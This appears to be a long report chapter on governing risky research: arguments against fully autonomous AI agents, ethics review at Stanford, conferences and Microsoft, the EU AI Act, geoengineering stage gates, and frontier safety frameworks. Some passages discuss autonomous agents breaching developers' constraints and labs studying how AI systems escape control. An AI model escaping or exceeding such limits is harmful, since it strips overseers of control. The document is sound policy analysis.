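The Zurich team could have asked a similar question in a better way, but Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to building such agents, however carefully a lab builds them. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sort AI systems into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, then picks the tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code.

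Mitchell and colleagues begin with the premise that each step up the scale of agent autonomy transfers some control from people to the system. But the scale doesn't measure what the system can reach. An agent in a sealed test environment may write and run code without affecting anything outside, while a lower-level agent with a company's bank login could empty the account. Mitchell and colleagues define their target as systems that run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the sealed agent. However, their description of the top level omits those words, and without them the argument would forbid ordinary coding assistants.

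A second premise is that giving up control increases the risk to people. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including privacy, security and accuracy, and concluded that risk rises with autonomy for most of them. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code may create a breach the developers did not foresee. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and includes no measured accident rates.

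Human control also fails, as it did when the Uber test driver was looking at a phone. Mitchell and colleagues cite a case in which it worked, a false alarm in 1980 when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by cross-checking the warning systems. Any comparison should use the supervision that people actually provide, which may not be much after months of watching uneventful screens.

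The argument depends most on the premise that full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against the risk. But Mitchell and colleagues also accept that agents can become more helpful and efficient as they become more autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with that premise. Many customers want an agent so that they don't have to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance, and that even artificial general intelligence, which some supporters hope will help solve climate change and hunger, should leave people some control. It would be useful to know how much full autonomy adds to what an agent restricted to approved tools can already do. They do not measure this, and the answer probably differs between booking travel and running a laboratory.

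The conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody should build a system that is too risky to use, which Mitchell and colleagues hardly discuss. A lab might build one in isolation to learn how such systems escape control and how to stop them. But the isolation might fail, and a company that has paid for a powerful agent will be tempted to sell it. Calls to prohibit superintelligence face the same difficulty.

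The argument works best when limited to agents that can remove their own limits while connected to systems that other people depend on. Most users of such an agent would mean no harm, so the second ground fits poorly. The fourth fits better, because most people exposed to the agent's mistakes would not have chosen to switch it on.

### Three defences of going ahead

Researchers sometimes answer such objections by saying that knowledge is neutral until someone uses it. This is a good defence of work that is far from any application or has many applications. A better theory of how people change their minds, for example, could help both teachers and fraudsters, and nobody can tell in advance who will gain more. The defence is weak when a tool is nearly finished, and AI research can lead to products quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the first commercial text-to-image products appeared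 less than a year after the initial research. The defence also fails to answer the first and fourth grounds, because participants are hurt or deceived before the research produces any knowledge.

Holding back can reduce expected harm even if someone else is likely to do the research, which labs commonly give as another reason to go ahead. If a lab believes there is an 80% chance that a rival will produce the same harmful result within a year, and the harm would be equally bad either way, holding back still removes a fifth of that year's expected harm. It may also delay the rest by some months, giving others time to prepare. Such an estimate is usually a guess by people who want to go ahead, and the rival may be making the same guess about them.

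This defence succeeds when the rival's work is demonstrably under way, the lab's own work wrongs nobody, and the lab would handle the result better, for instance by warning those at risk and helping them fix the weakness. The Zurich draft contains a version of the argument: malicious actors could use AI to manipulate opinion on a large scale, so platforms need to understand the threat. That is a good reason to study persuasion, but the fact that manipulators would ignore consent doesn't excuse a university for doing the same.

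The third defence is that refusing the research forfeits its benefits. Reviewers can easily underrate this loss, because people rarely complain about missing a treatment that was never developed. The defence is most convincing when the benefit is specific and likely, there is no safer way to achieve it, and the people taking the risk are those who would benefit. It would be strong for a speech recogniser for people who stutter, if people who stutter had agreed to test it. The University of Zurich used a version of this defence when it called suppressing the results disproportionate. The moderators answered that earlier research had already covered the subject, and that publication would encourage other researchers to do the same. Both objections had merit, though the earlier research did not include a field experiment of this kind.

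### Where European law draws lines

The European Union has settled some of these arguments for products. The AI Act has banned the following practices since February 2025:

- using manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
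- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely in public in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

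A later amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. This ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Nudification clearly falls under the second ground. The ban on emotion recognition rests partly on the third, because the Act's preamble expresses serious doubts about the science.

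The Act is much more lenient towards research. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act may therefore allow a lab to study how to infer sexual orientation from faces, provided that the lab never puts the system into service for anything else. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

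The Zurich experiment was running when the ban on manipulation took effect. Even if the Act applied to a Swiss university, the researchers could have argued that their system was exempt because it existed only for research, and a regulator would have had to show that significant harm was likely. The exemption protects legitimate science, including research on manipulation. It also leaves most decisions about what to investigate to labs, funders and ethics committees.

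The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (16 November 2026) is a joint statement on the pace of AI by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The two groups argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that safety and security should be "absolute prerequisites" for development as well as deployment. They say low-risk applications may move faster, but deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and to learn from near misses as well as failures.

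This is milder than the position of Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that developers should not build fully autonomous AI. Reversibility is a useful addition to the four grounds because a lab that is unsure whether its project will do harm can at least ask whether it could undo the result.

### Choices short of refusal

A reviewer who can only approve or reject projects will probably approve too many, because rejecting a colleague's project is unpleasant and the evidence is rarely conclusive. Three intermediate choices suit different problems.

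A committee can correct a bad method by attaching conditions to its approval. In the Zurich case, it could have allowed the study only if the researchers obtained the moderators' permission, invented no identities and told the participants afterwards. If the moderators had refused, the team would have had to find volunteers elsewhere. Such conditions must be binding, and researchers should return to the committee if they substantially change their plan. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reviewing high-risk projects in several stages, for example once when researchers collect data and again before they publish. Conditions cannot fix a project that has no scientific basis. For example, better privacy protection for the people in the photographs would not make it possible to infer criminality from their faces.

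Delay is useful when a defence is being developed. A lab that has found a method for running convincing fake accounts might wait until platforms can detect them. The lab should say what defence it is waiting for and who will decide when that defence is ready. Otherwise an impatient executive can end the delay at any time, or a worthwhile project can be abandoned because the delay never ends.

Restricted publication suits research whose findings are useful to many people but whose methods are mainly useful to attackers. A team could report how often AI replies changed people's minds but withhold the prompts and the software that posted the replies. Withholding methods does not help participants whom the researchers have already deceived. The Zurich moderators wanted the whole study suppressed to deter others, but by then it was too late to keep the findings private because the draft was already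 circulating. When public access to the draft ended, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded. A lab therefore has to decide what to withhold before anyone shares a draft.

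## Reviewing proposals and papers for harm to society

Someone has to examine a project before it can be delayed, refused or made to meet conditions. In an ethics review, people examine a proposal or paper and can approve it, ask for changes or recommend refusal. Universities have had committees for this since the 1960s, but most AI research never reaches them, and when it does, the committees rarely consider harm to society.

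### What ethics committees leave out

The US committees, known as IRBs, follow federal rules that grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979. The report was written in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. Under these rules, an IRB assessing risk should disregard the "possible long-range effects" of using the findings. This restriction has some merit, since without it a committee could block a study of policing because its members disliked what politicians might do with the results.

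Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point to a second gap. The rules cover research about human subjects, and many IRBs hold that a study of an algorithm is not about people. A team that trains a system on photographs anyone can download may therefore need no approval, whatever the system is for.

The Ada Lovelace Institute held workshops with 42 people from research institutions, along with eight interviews, and found similar gaps in universities and companies more widely. Committees usually review a project once, before it starts, when some of its harms are not yet visible. Members are often unpaid and short of time or training. The committees' principles come from medicine and are based on the assumption that researchers deal directly with their subjects, but someone whose posts end up in a training set may never hear of the project. Company committees tend to have more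 money, but many keep their procedures and decisions secret and make outside experts sign non-disclosure agreements. In extreme cases, this secrecy has made research partners suspicious of the whole process.

The institute recommended that committees ask researchers for a statement on the social effects of their work. It also wanted committees to include members from other disciplines and people whom the research will affect. It wanted funders to pay for members' time and corporate labs to be more open about their decisions.

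Progress since that report came out in December 2022 has been uneven. According to UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, Britain's arts and humanities funder built the recommendations into its responsible AI programme. The US National Science Foundation was still asking for advice on the subject in 2024. Its applicants already describe how their work could benefit society, and Stanford HAI (2024) suggested in reply that they also describe how it could do harm. More conferences now ask authors about harm, and Microsoft publishes figures on its internal reviews. IRBs still do not consider the wider effects of research, as Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) note in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*.

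### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to cover what the IRB leaves out. It has leverage because the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards grants for AI research, agreed not to release a grant until the research team had completed the review. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, describe five steps.

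1. **Statement.** Along with the grant application, the researchers write a page or more about the risks their project poses to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out what researchers in their field should do about such risks and how their own design does it. The organisers added this second part because early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.
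2. **Merit review.** HAI judges the scientific merit of all applications as usual, and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. **Panel.** At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The panel has included anthropologists, historians, philosophers, sociologists, doctors and computer scientists. Members write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score that the researchers do not see. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
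4. **Feedback.** Every team receives the comments, and the panel asks some teams to respond. The first comments are anonymous, and the panel's chairs handle the later rounds by email or in a meeting, so that members do not have to argue openly with colleagues.
5. **Release of funds.** The panel recommends the project for funding or, as a last resort, recommends against it. HAI makes the final decision.

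One of the larger proposals was for AI tutoring systems. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, which students the data would represent, and what would happen if the software learned to keep as many students as possible engaged. The easiest way to do that might be to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out, who are often poorer. The researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups, and consulting experts in educational equity throughout.

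The panel got less from a team that wanted to measure stress at work with sensors. The team acknowledged in its statement that oppressive employers and governments might use the technology, but offered no specific protection. After a meeting with one of the chairs, the researchers wrote about keeping their data secure, which did not address what a company might do with the sensors. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, though such explanations will do little to deter an employer who wants to monitor staff.

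### The first year's results

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) to respond to its concerns, three of them more than once. It rejected none of the proposals. Every team may have found an adequate answer, or the panel may have been reluctant to turn down colleagues. At least one member had wanted to veto several projects.

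The panel raised ethical issues that the researchers had missed on 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without asking for a response. Applicants also confused harm to society with matters for the IRB, such as participants' consent, in 14 of the 35 statements. Deng and colleagues found the same confusion among all but two of the 25 company researchers they interviewed, even though some of them worked on responsible AI.

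Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those who had been through further rounds with the panel.

In the survey, 58% of respondents said the review had mattered. This is useful to know because researchers who resent a review can treat it as a formality. But the figure does not show how many designs changed, or by how much. There was no earlier survey to compare it with, researchers on a third of the projects did not respond, and some had applied to HAI partly because it had an ethics review. Respondents may also have been polite about the review because their next grant might depend on it.

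The interviews are more informative because the interviewers asked researchers to name specific changes. Four of the 16 researchers could name one, and two of those four described it as significant. Six said it was too early in their projects to tell but expected some effect, and five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments could have made a difference but came after the team had collected the data in question. Some of those who changed nothing had low-risk projects that may not have needed changing. A better measure would compare each original proposal with what the team built. The organisers planned to use the researchers' annual grant reports to ask about the statements, which would supply some of the evidence.

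Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes one project that changed after review. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, proposed buildings that sense how their occupants feel and adapt to them. The panel worried that an employer could use the sensors to watch staff, a possibility the team had not thought through. The researchers began looking for new ways to anonymize the data and expanded the project to study what people do and do not want done with such information.

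By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. One team planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They offered to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel voluntarily. The panel then started work on a general framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

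HAI's 2024 submission includes no count of refusals and no new survey of influence, so the best evidence about changed designs still comes from the first year. According to the submission, when a team can't reduce a serious risk far enough, the panel explains to the team why the benefits do not outweigh the risk and informs the funder.

### Review at publication

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference organisers also control something that researchers want. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require authors to discuss the possible social consequences of their work, good and bad. The organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers that year, rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. In 2021 they made the requirement more flexible by moving the question about harm into a general checklist. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and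 colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 ethics review led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection. The organisers of ICLR, another major conference, reported screening 190 papers in 2023 that reviewers had flagged by ticking a box to ask for an ethics review.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes three ways for conferences to organise ethics review. They can ask ordinary reviewers to consider ethics, assign it to the senior reviewers who oversee them, or recruit a separate committee for flagged papers. Ordinary reviewers may lack the expertise, or the patience to examine the data and code. With a separate committee, only its members need thorough training, but it still depends on an ordinary reviewer to notice the problem.

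The statements have been disappointing. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of the NeurIPS 2020 statements that found their quality uneven. Of the 25 company researchers they interviewed, 16 said they began to think about the statement only when the paper was nearly due. By then they would have finished most of the work, so writing the statement could affect how they described the research but could do little to change it.

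### What happened to flagged papers

Rejected authors usually revise their paper and submit it elsewhere, where the new reviewers may not know about the earlier objections. Nishi and colleagues used these resubmissions to test whether ethics flags change the research itself or only the paper. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Flagged papers rose from 107 a year in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, although the conference also grew a great deal. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected. The researchers searched for later public versions of these, allowing for changes of title and authors, and read each likely pair by hand, which left 446 resubmissions. For each one, they located the reviewer's ethical concern, compared the relevant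 parts of the two versions, and recorded what had changed.

| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as limitations or discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, data access or release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

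In 83% of cases, the authors had changed nothing relevant or had mainly changed the wording. In the other 17%, they had made changes such as removing identifying details, adding safety tests, obtaining consent or restricting access to data. They may have made even these changes for their own reasons.

Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers could easily miss it. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed. One called peer review "an editorial process", and another thought it was closer to a coin flip than a reason to change the research.

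The study is the best available test of whether changes last, but 83% is not quite a failure rate. A team that abandoned a harmful project because of a flag would have no resubmission to find, and Nishi and colleagues traced only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Flags can also be mistaken, or call for something the authors already do, in which case the authors are right to change nothing. The analysis leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, which are the ones on which a conference could still impose conditions. The study also doesn't compare how authors respond to flags with how they respond to technical criticism. If they ignore most technical criticism too after a rejection, the problem is with resubmission in general, and the interviews suggest that this is part of the explanation.

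Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and state whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without telling the other reviewers. This would keep one reviewer's mistake from biasing the others, while making it harder for authors to avoid a valid objection by submitting to another conference. They also suggest requiring a short, early ethics submission before authors can submit the full paper.

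### Reviews inside companies

Microsoft's research division has had an ethics programme since 2013, which includes an institutional review board (IRB) registered with the US government since 2017. Bernstein and colleagues drew on the programme for Stanford's review process and praise it for considering communities and societies as well as individuals. Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* describes the programme's purpose more narrowly, as protecting the people who take part in academic research.

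The other review covers what the company calls sensitive uses, and it deals mainly with products. Teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about such uses, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets priority for healthcare;
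- cause serious physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft also reviewed almost 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in those 12 months. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) put the 2024 figure at just over 1,300. To cope with the volume, Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply.

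These figures show how many cases were submitted but not what the reviewers did with them. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company said it had declined to build or deploy some applications. It also restricts some services, including facial recognition and synthetic voices, to customers it has approved. Outsiders judging such a process would want to know how many proposals the reviewers refused or changed, and at what stage.

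A review of products can miss research that has not yet become a product. Deng and colleagues interviewed researchers at 12 technology companies, who often thought that product teams should deal with any harm because those teams decide how to use the research. But confidentiality rules could prevent researchers from learning whether a product team had adopted their work. One group published the limitations of its image-description models only after the product team had built the work into new features. This is a form of the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found among AI agents.

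Junior staff were especially reluctant to speak up. One was working on software that swaps faces in images and worried that users under 18 might misuse it, but said nothing because the manager was excited about the project. Another researcher said layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged colleagues from raising concerns with their managers.

Deng and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft Research, designed a form with 16 questions about a project, its likely uses, the people it might affect, and what the team could do about the harms. Fifteen research interns tried it on their own projects for a week and spent an average of 81 minutes on it. Eleven agreed that it added value to their research. One had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, but realised while filling in the form that it could, and planned to change the design. These are again self-reports from volunteers,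 and a week is too short to show whether the interns made the changes they planned. A specialist who helped with the form had seen answers improve drastically at another organisation once researchers learned that managers and executives would read them.

### Design choices for a lab

A lab that sets up its own review has to decide whether to make it mandatory. In a voluntary system, someone has to suspect a problem before anyone looks for it. Facebook (2016), for example, described a system in which a research lead could send any proposal to a group of five experts. At Stanford, 37% of the respondents whose projects had passed without further rounds said they would do the review again only if they had to. All those who had been through further rounds said they would do it voluntarily, but they could not have known that beforehand.

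A mandatory form also gives junior researchers an excuse to mention a risk they would otherwise keep quiet about. But people fill in compulsory forms carelessly, as they did with the conference statements. A lab can reduce this by keeping the form short and making sure someone replies to it. It does not need to give every project a full panel. Stanford's organisers thought an initial screening by staff could roughly halve the number of proposals academics had to read.

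The evidence that early review works better is weak. A quarter of the Stanford interviewees could name a concrete change, while 17% of the ICLR resubmissions showed one, but the samples are small or selective and the figures measure different things. The better argument for early review is that projects are easier to change then, although a proposal may be too vague for anyone to see the harm. A lab should therefore review a project when choosing what to fund, and again when the plan changes or the team wants to publish. The second review should start with the promises the team made in the first.

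The remaining choice is whether reviewers should only advise or also have a veto. Researchers can easily ignore advice, as the Zurich team did when its ethics committee told it to follow Reddit's rules. Researchers who submitted papers to ICLR made concessions while reviewers had power over their papers, but often dropped those concessions afterwards. Stanford's panel has no veto, but teams cannot get their funding until the process is complete, and that was enough to make every team respond. Reviewers seem to need the power to hold back something researchers want for as long as the researchers' promises need checking. In a company, they could hold back staff, as Bernstein and colleagues suggest, or computing power, which OpenAI's executives already allocate by ranking projects.

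Most researchers surveyed at Stanford thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and none disagreed strongly. In interviews, several said the panel should do so only after giving the team a fair chance to respond. Some engineers feared the panel would start to weigh social benefit against scientific merit, or would block necessary research on dangerous subjects. A medical researcher asked why the panel should have such authority if it would face no consequences for approving a project that later did harm.

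A veto would also restrict researchers more in a company than in a university. A Stanford researcher whom the panel turned down could look for another funder, which is how Bernstein and colleagues answer the charge that the review threatens academic freedom. A company employee usually can't take the project elsewhere without changing jobs. A company that gives its reviewers a veto should therefore require written reasons and allow an appeal to someone other than the executive who wanted the project.

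## Setting points at which a project can be stopped

A stage gate is a point that a project may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Stanford's panel reviewed proposals before researchers got their grants, whereas a stage gate applies to a project that is already running. A long project can have several gates.

Before a stage begins, the funder or lab writes down what the team will have to show. The team, or someone acting for it, then collects the evidence. A panel reads it and decides whether the project passes, waits until it meets a particular condition, or stops. Until the project passes, the team doesn't get something it needs for the next stage, usually money. Manufacturers have long run product development this way, mainly to avoid spending money on products nobody will buy. In 2011 Britain's research councils used this process for an experiment that was legal and almost certainly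 harmless but might lead to something much larger.

### The SPICE balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a research project by four British universities. According to SRM360's *SPICE*, it began in 2010 and ran for three and a half years. The researchers studied whether reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned to fly a tethered helium balloon one kilometre above a field in eastern England and pump water up a hose to it. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind so that they could model a system 20 kilometres high.

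Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, who led the project, put the amount of water at 150 litres, or two baths, in *Testbed news* (The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2012). *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports that the universities' ethics committees approved the test on condition that it was safe and legal. The research councils still held back the money for the balloon until a panel had judged the test against five criteria.

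*Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) lists the five members of the panel that met in June 2011: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, is also one of the three people who wrote the framework for responsible innovation, so the panel was trying out its chair's own theory as well as assessing the balloon project.

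| Criterion | Result | What the panel still wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed | |
| It complies with the relevant regulations | Passed | |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders, and has taken advice on this | Pending | A plan for communicating with people near the site |
| The team has described future uses and their effects, and has a way to review them as knowledge grows | Pending | A "living document" on risks, ethics and social effects |
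| The team has ways to find out what the public and stakeholders think of those uses | Pending | Consultation with stakeholders, such as environmental groups |

A safety officer and a lawyer could have checked the first two criteria, and the balloon would have flown if those had been the only ones. The other three turn the dimensions of responsible innovation into conditions the project had to meet.

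Taken literally, though, the last two criteria are rather easy to satisfy. A team could meet the fourth by describing terrible effects and promising to monitor them. It could meet the fifth by showing that it had a way to find out what people thought, even if they turned out to be strongly opposed to the project. None of the five criteria specified a finding that would end the project. They also didn't cover ownership of the technology, which turned out to matter.

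### The public dialogue and the campaigners

The evidence on public opinion came from workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, reported in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013). Recruiters approached people in public places and told them only that the subject was society's response to climate change. On the first day, participants learned about four ways of engineering the climate. They went home and explained what they had learned to a friend or relative, then returned for a half-day session on the project's balloon, where they wrote their own questions and put them to an engineer from the project.

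Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with spraying particles into the stratosphere. They accepted the test on the condition that it was safe, the researchers were open about it, and somebody was working on international rules. Some also objected to the order of the work. One participant thought it wasteful to develop a delivery system before knowing whether the particles would be useful.

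The panel accepted this as meeting the public half of the fifth criterion. It also used the participants' worries to decide what else to ask of the team, including the communication plan and the living document, which was a modest but traceable effect. Pidgeon and colleagues observe that the results of public engagement often have "nowhere to go", but at this gate the panel could act on them.

The workshops deliberately left out people who already had strong views, since the method works rather like a jury. Those people soon made themselves heard. In September 2011, with three criteria still open, the researchers announced the experiment as "the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK" (quoted in Stilgoe, 2015, *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*). They could also have described it as releasing two baths of water over a field, and the third criterion concerned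 this choice of description.

More than fifty organisations signed a petition against the test, according to a New Yorker article that Watson quoted on The Reluctant Geoengineer. In an open letter to the British minister responsible for climate policy, campaign groups called the project a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions. They thought it would suggest to other countries that Britain was negotiating in bad faith. The funders postponed the test for at least six months so that the team could consult stakeholders, as the panel had asked in June.

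For that consultation, Stilgoe and colleagues interviewed 29 people, including 12 from campaign and aid groups and 11 scientists, and held a workshop for 15. Participants widely agreed both that the test itself posed no direct environmental risk and that it was contentious. "The purpose was the problem", one of them said. The interviewers chose people who were critical but constructive, so the sample can't show how common such views were. The objection to the test's purpose does explain why a better risk assessment would not have helped the team.

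### Why the balloon never flew

On 16 May 2012 Watson announced that the partners had agreed to cancel the test. The people involved have given three explanations, but they differ on how much each one mattered.

Watson began the statement by saying that no international agreement covered this kind of research. Watson also personally felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, though many colleagues disagreed. The lack of rules can't be the whole explanation, because there were none when the team proposed the test either. The difference was that people had since spent a year asking about them.

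The second explanation is a patent application for the delivery system, which Peter Davidson, a consultant, had submitted with two Cambridge engineers on the project, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne. The application dated from before SPICE was proposed, but the rest of the team heard about it only a year into the project. Several members, including Watson, were dismayed because the partners had all promised to publish their results and not to profit from them. The research councils started an outside investigation. Pidgeon and colleagues treat the patent as the main cause of the cancellation. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* notes that nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, but some colleagues feared that opponents would use the patent against the project.

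Hunt blamed the research council, which he said had taken a very long time to approve the test. "We've decided we've had enough of waiting", he told Physics World. Hunt was one of the people behind the patent, so he had some reason to prefer this account, but Watson's statement supports part of it. The test was supposed to supply data for the project's own computer models, and the data lost value as the project went on, so postponing the test any further would have amounted to cancelling it.

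The delay was probably decisive, because it gave the other two problems time to affect the outcome. If the research councils had paid for the balloon in September 2011, it might well have flown before the team had dealt with the patent. The gate does well on the first test of influence for the balloon but badly for SPICE as a whole, since the panel met after the councils had funded the project. On the second test, the decision certainly changed, and the original plan is on record. But the panel asked for more consultation rather than refusing the balloon test, and the researchers then gave it up. The change also lasted, and the project finished with laboratory work and simulations, though Hunt hoped to try something smaller when the moment was right.

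It is less clear whether this was a good result. Campaigners had objected that the research was full of uncertainties, and the team reasonably answered that the test was meant to reduce them. The gate stopped the part of the project that people could see, while the study of which particles to spray carried on indoors. Stilgoe and colleagues also mention E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from about the same time. It was plainly relevant to climate engineering, but its researchers did not call it that, and it escaped much of the attention. If a project's label decides whether it has to pass a gate, researchers will learn to choose labels that avoid the gate.

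### SCoPEx

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have gone further than SPICE. Its researchers wanted to release small amounts of material, such as calcium carbonate, from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on the experiment. The committee devised a review that covered engineering safety, finances, law, scientific merit and engagement with society, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*.

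The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing anything. SSC, the state-owned company that runs the site, made a favourable recommendation from the committee a "basic prerequisite" for the flight (*Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University*). Harvard had asked the committee only for guidance, so this condition from a supplier gave the committee considerably more power.

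The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, then joined Swedish environmental groups in sending the committee an *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*. They demanded that the researchers abandon the flight because of where the technology could lead. The committee recommended that no SCoPEx research take place in Sweden until the public there had been able to discuss it, and SSC called the flight off. The committee expected a delay until about 2022, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021).

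The discussion never took place. In March 2024, *An Update on SCoPEx*, by the Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock, reported that the researchers had suspended work in August 2023 and that the principal investigator, Frank Keutsch, had given up the experiment. Keutsch said he stopped because it was time for other lines of research, and the university's wider programme on solar geoengineering continues. The case for the committee's influence is therefore strong for the Swedish flight, although the campaigners' letter also deserves some credit, but weak for the end of the project three years later.

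A former chair of the committee thinks it started too late. SCoPEx had existed as an idea for several years before anyone appointed a committee, according to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024). By then the members could not affect the early choices, and outsiders suspected that Harvard had created the committee to justify the experiment. The former chair also argues that the research team needed as much expertise in social science as in engineering to act on the advice it got. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, published in the journal *Science*, committee members argue that standard or central rules, set up in advance, would reduce such tensions.

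### Frontier safety frameworks

The nearest equivalent in AI is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for which model capabilities require it to add particular safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. It covers abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in AI research that could speed up the development of AI itself. A model reaches the "high" threshold in biology if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI may then release the model only with safeguards that make the risk of severe harm small enough. At the next threshold, "critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Employees run the tests. An internal safety group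 reviews the results and makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a board committee can overrule them.

Tests do not always show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help to someone making weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. This is a sensible default, because a company that waited for proof of danger would decide every doubtful case in favour of release.

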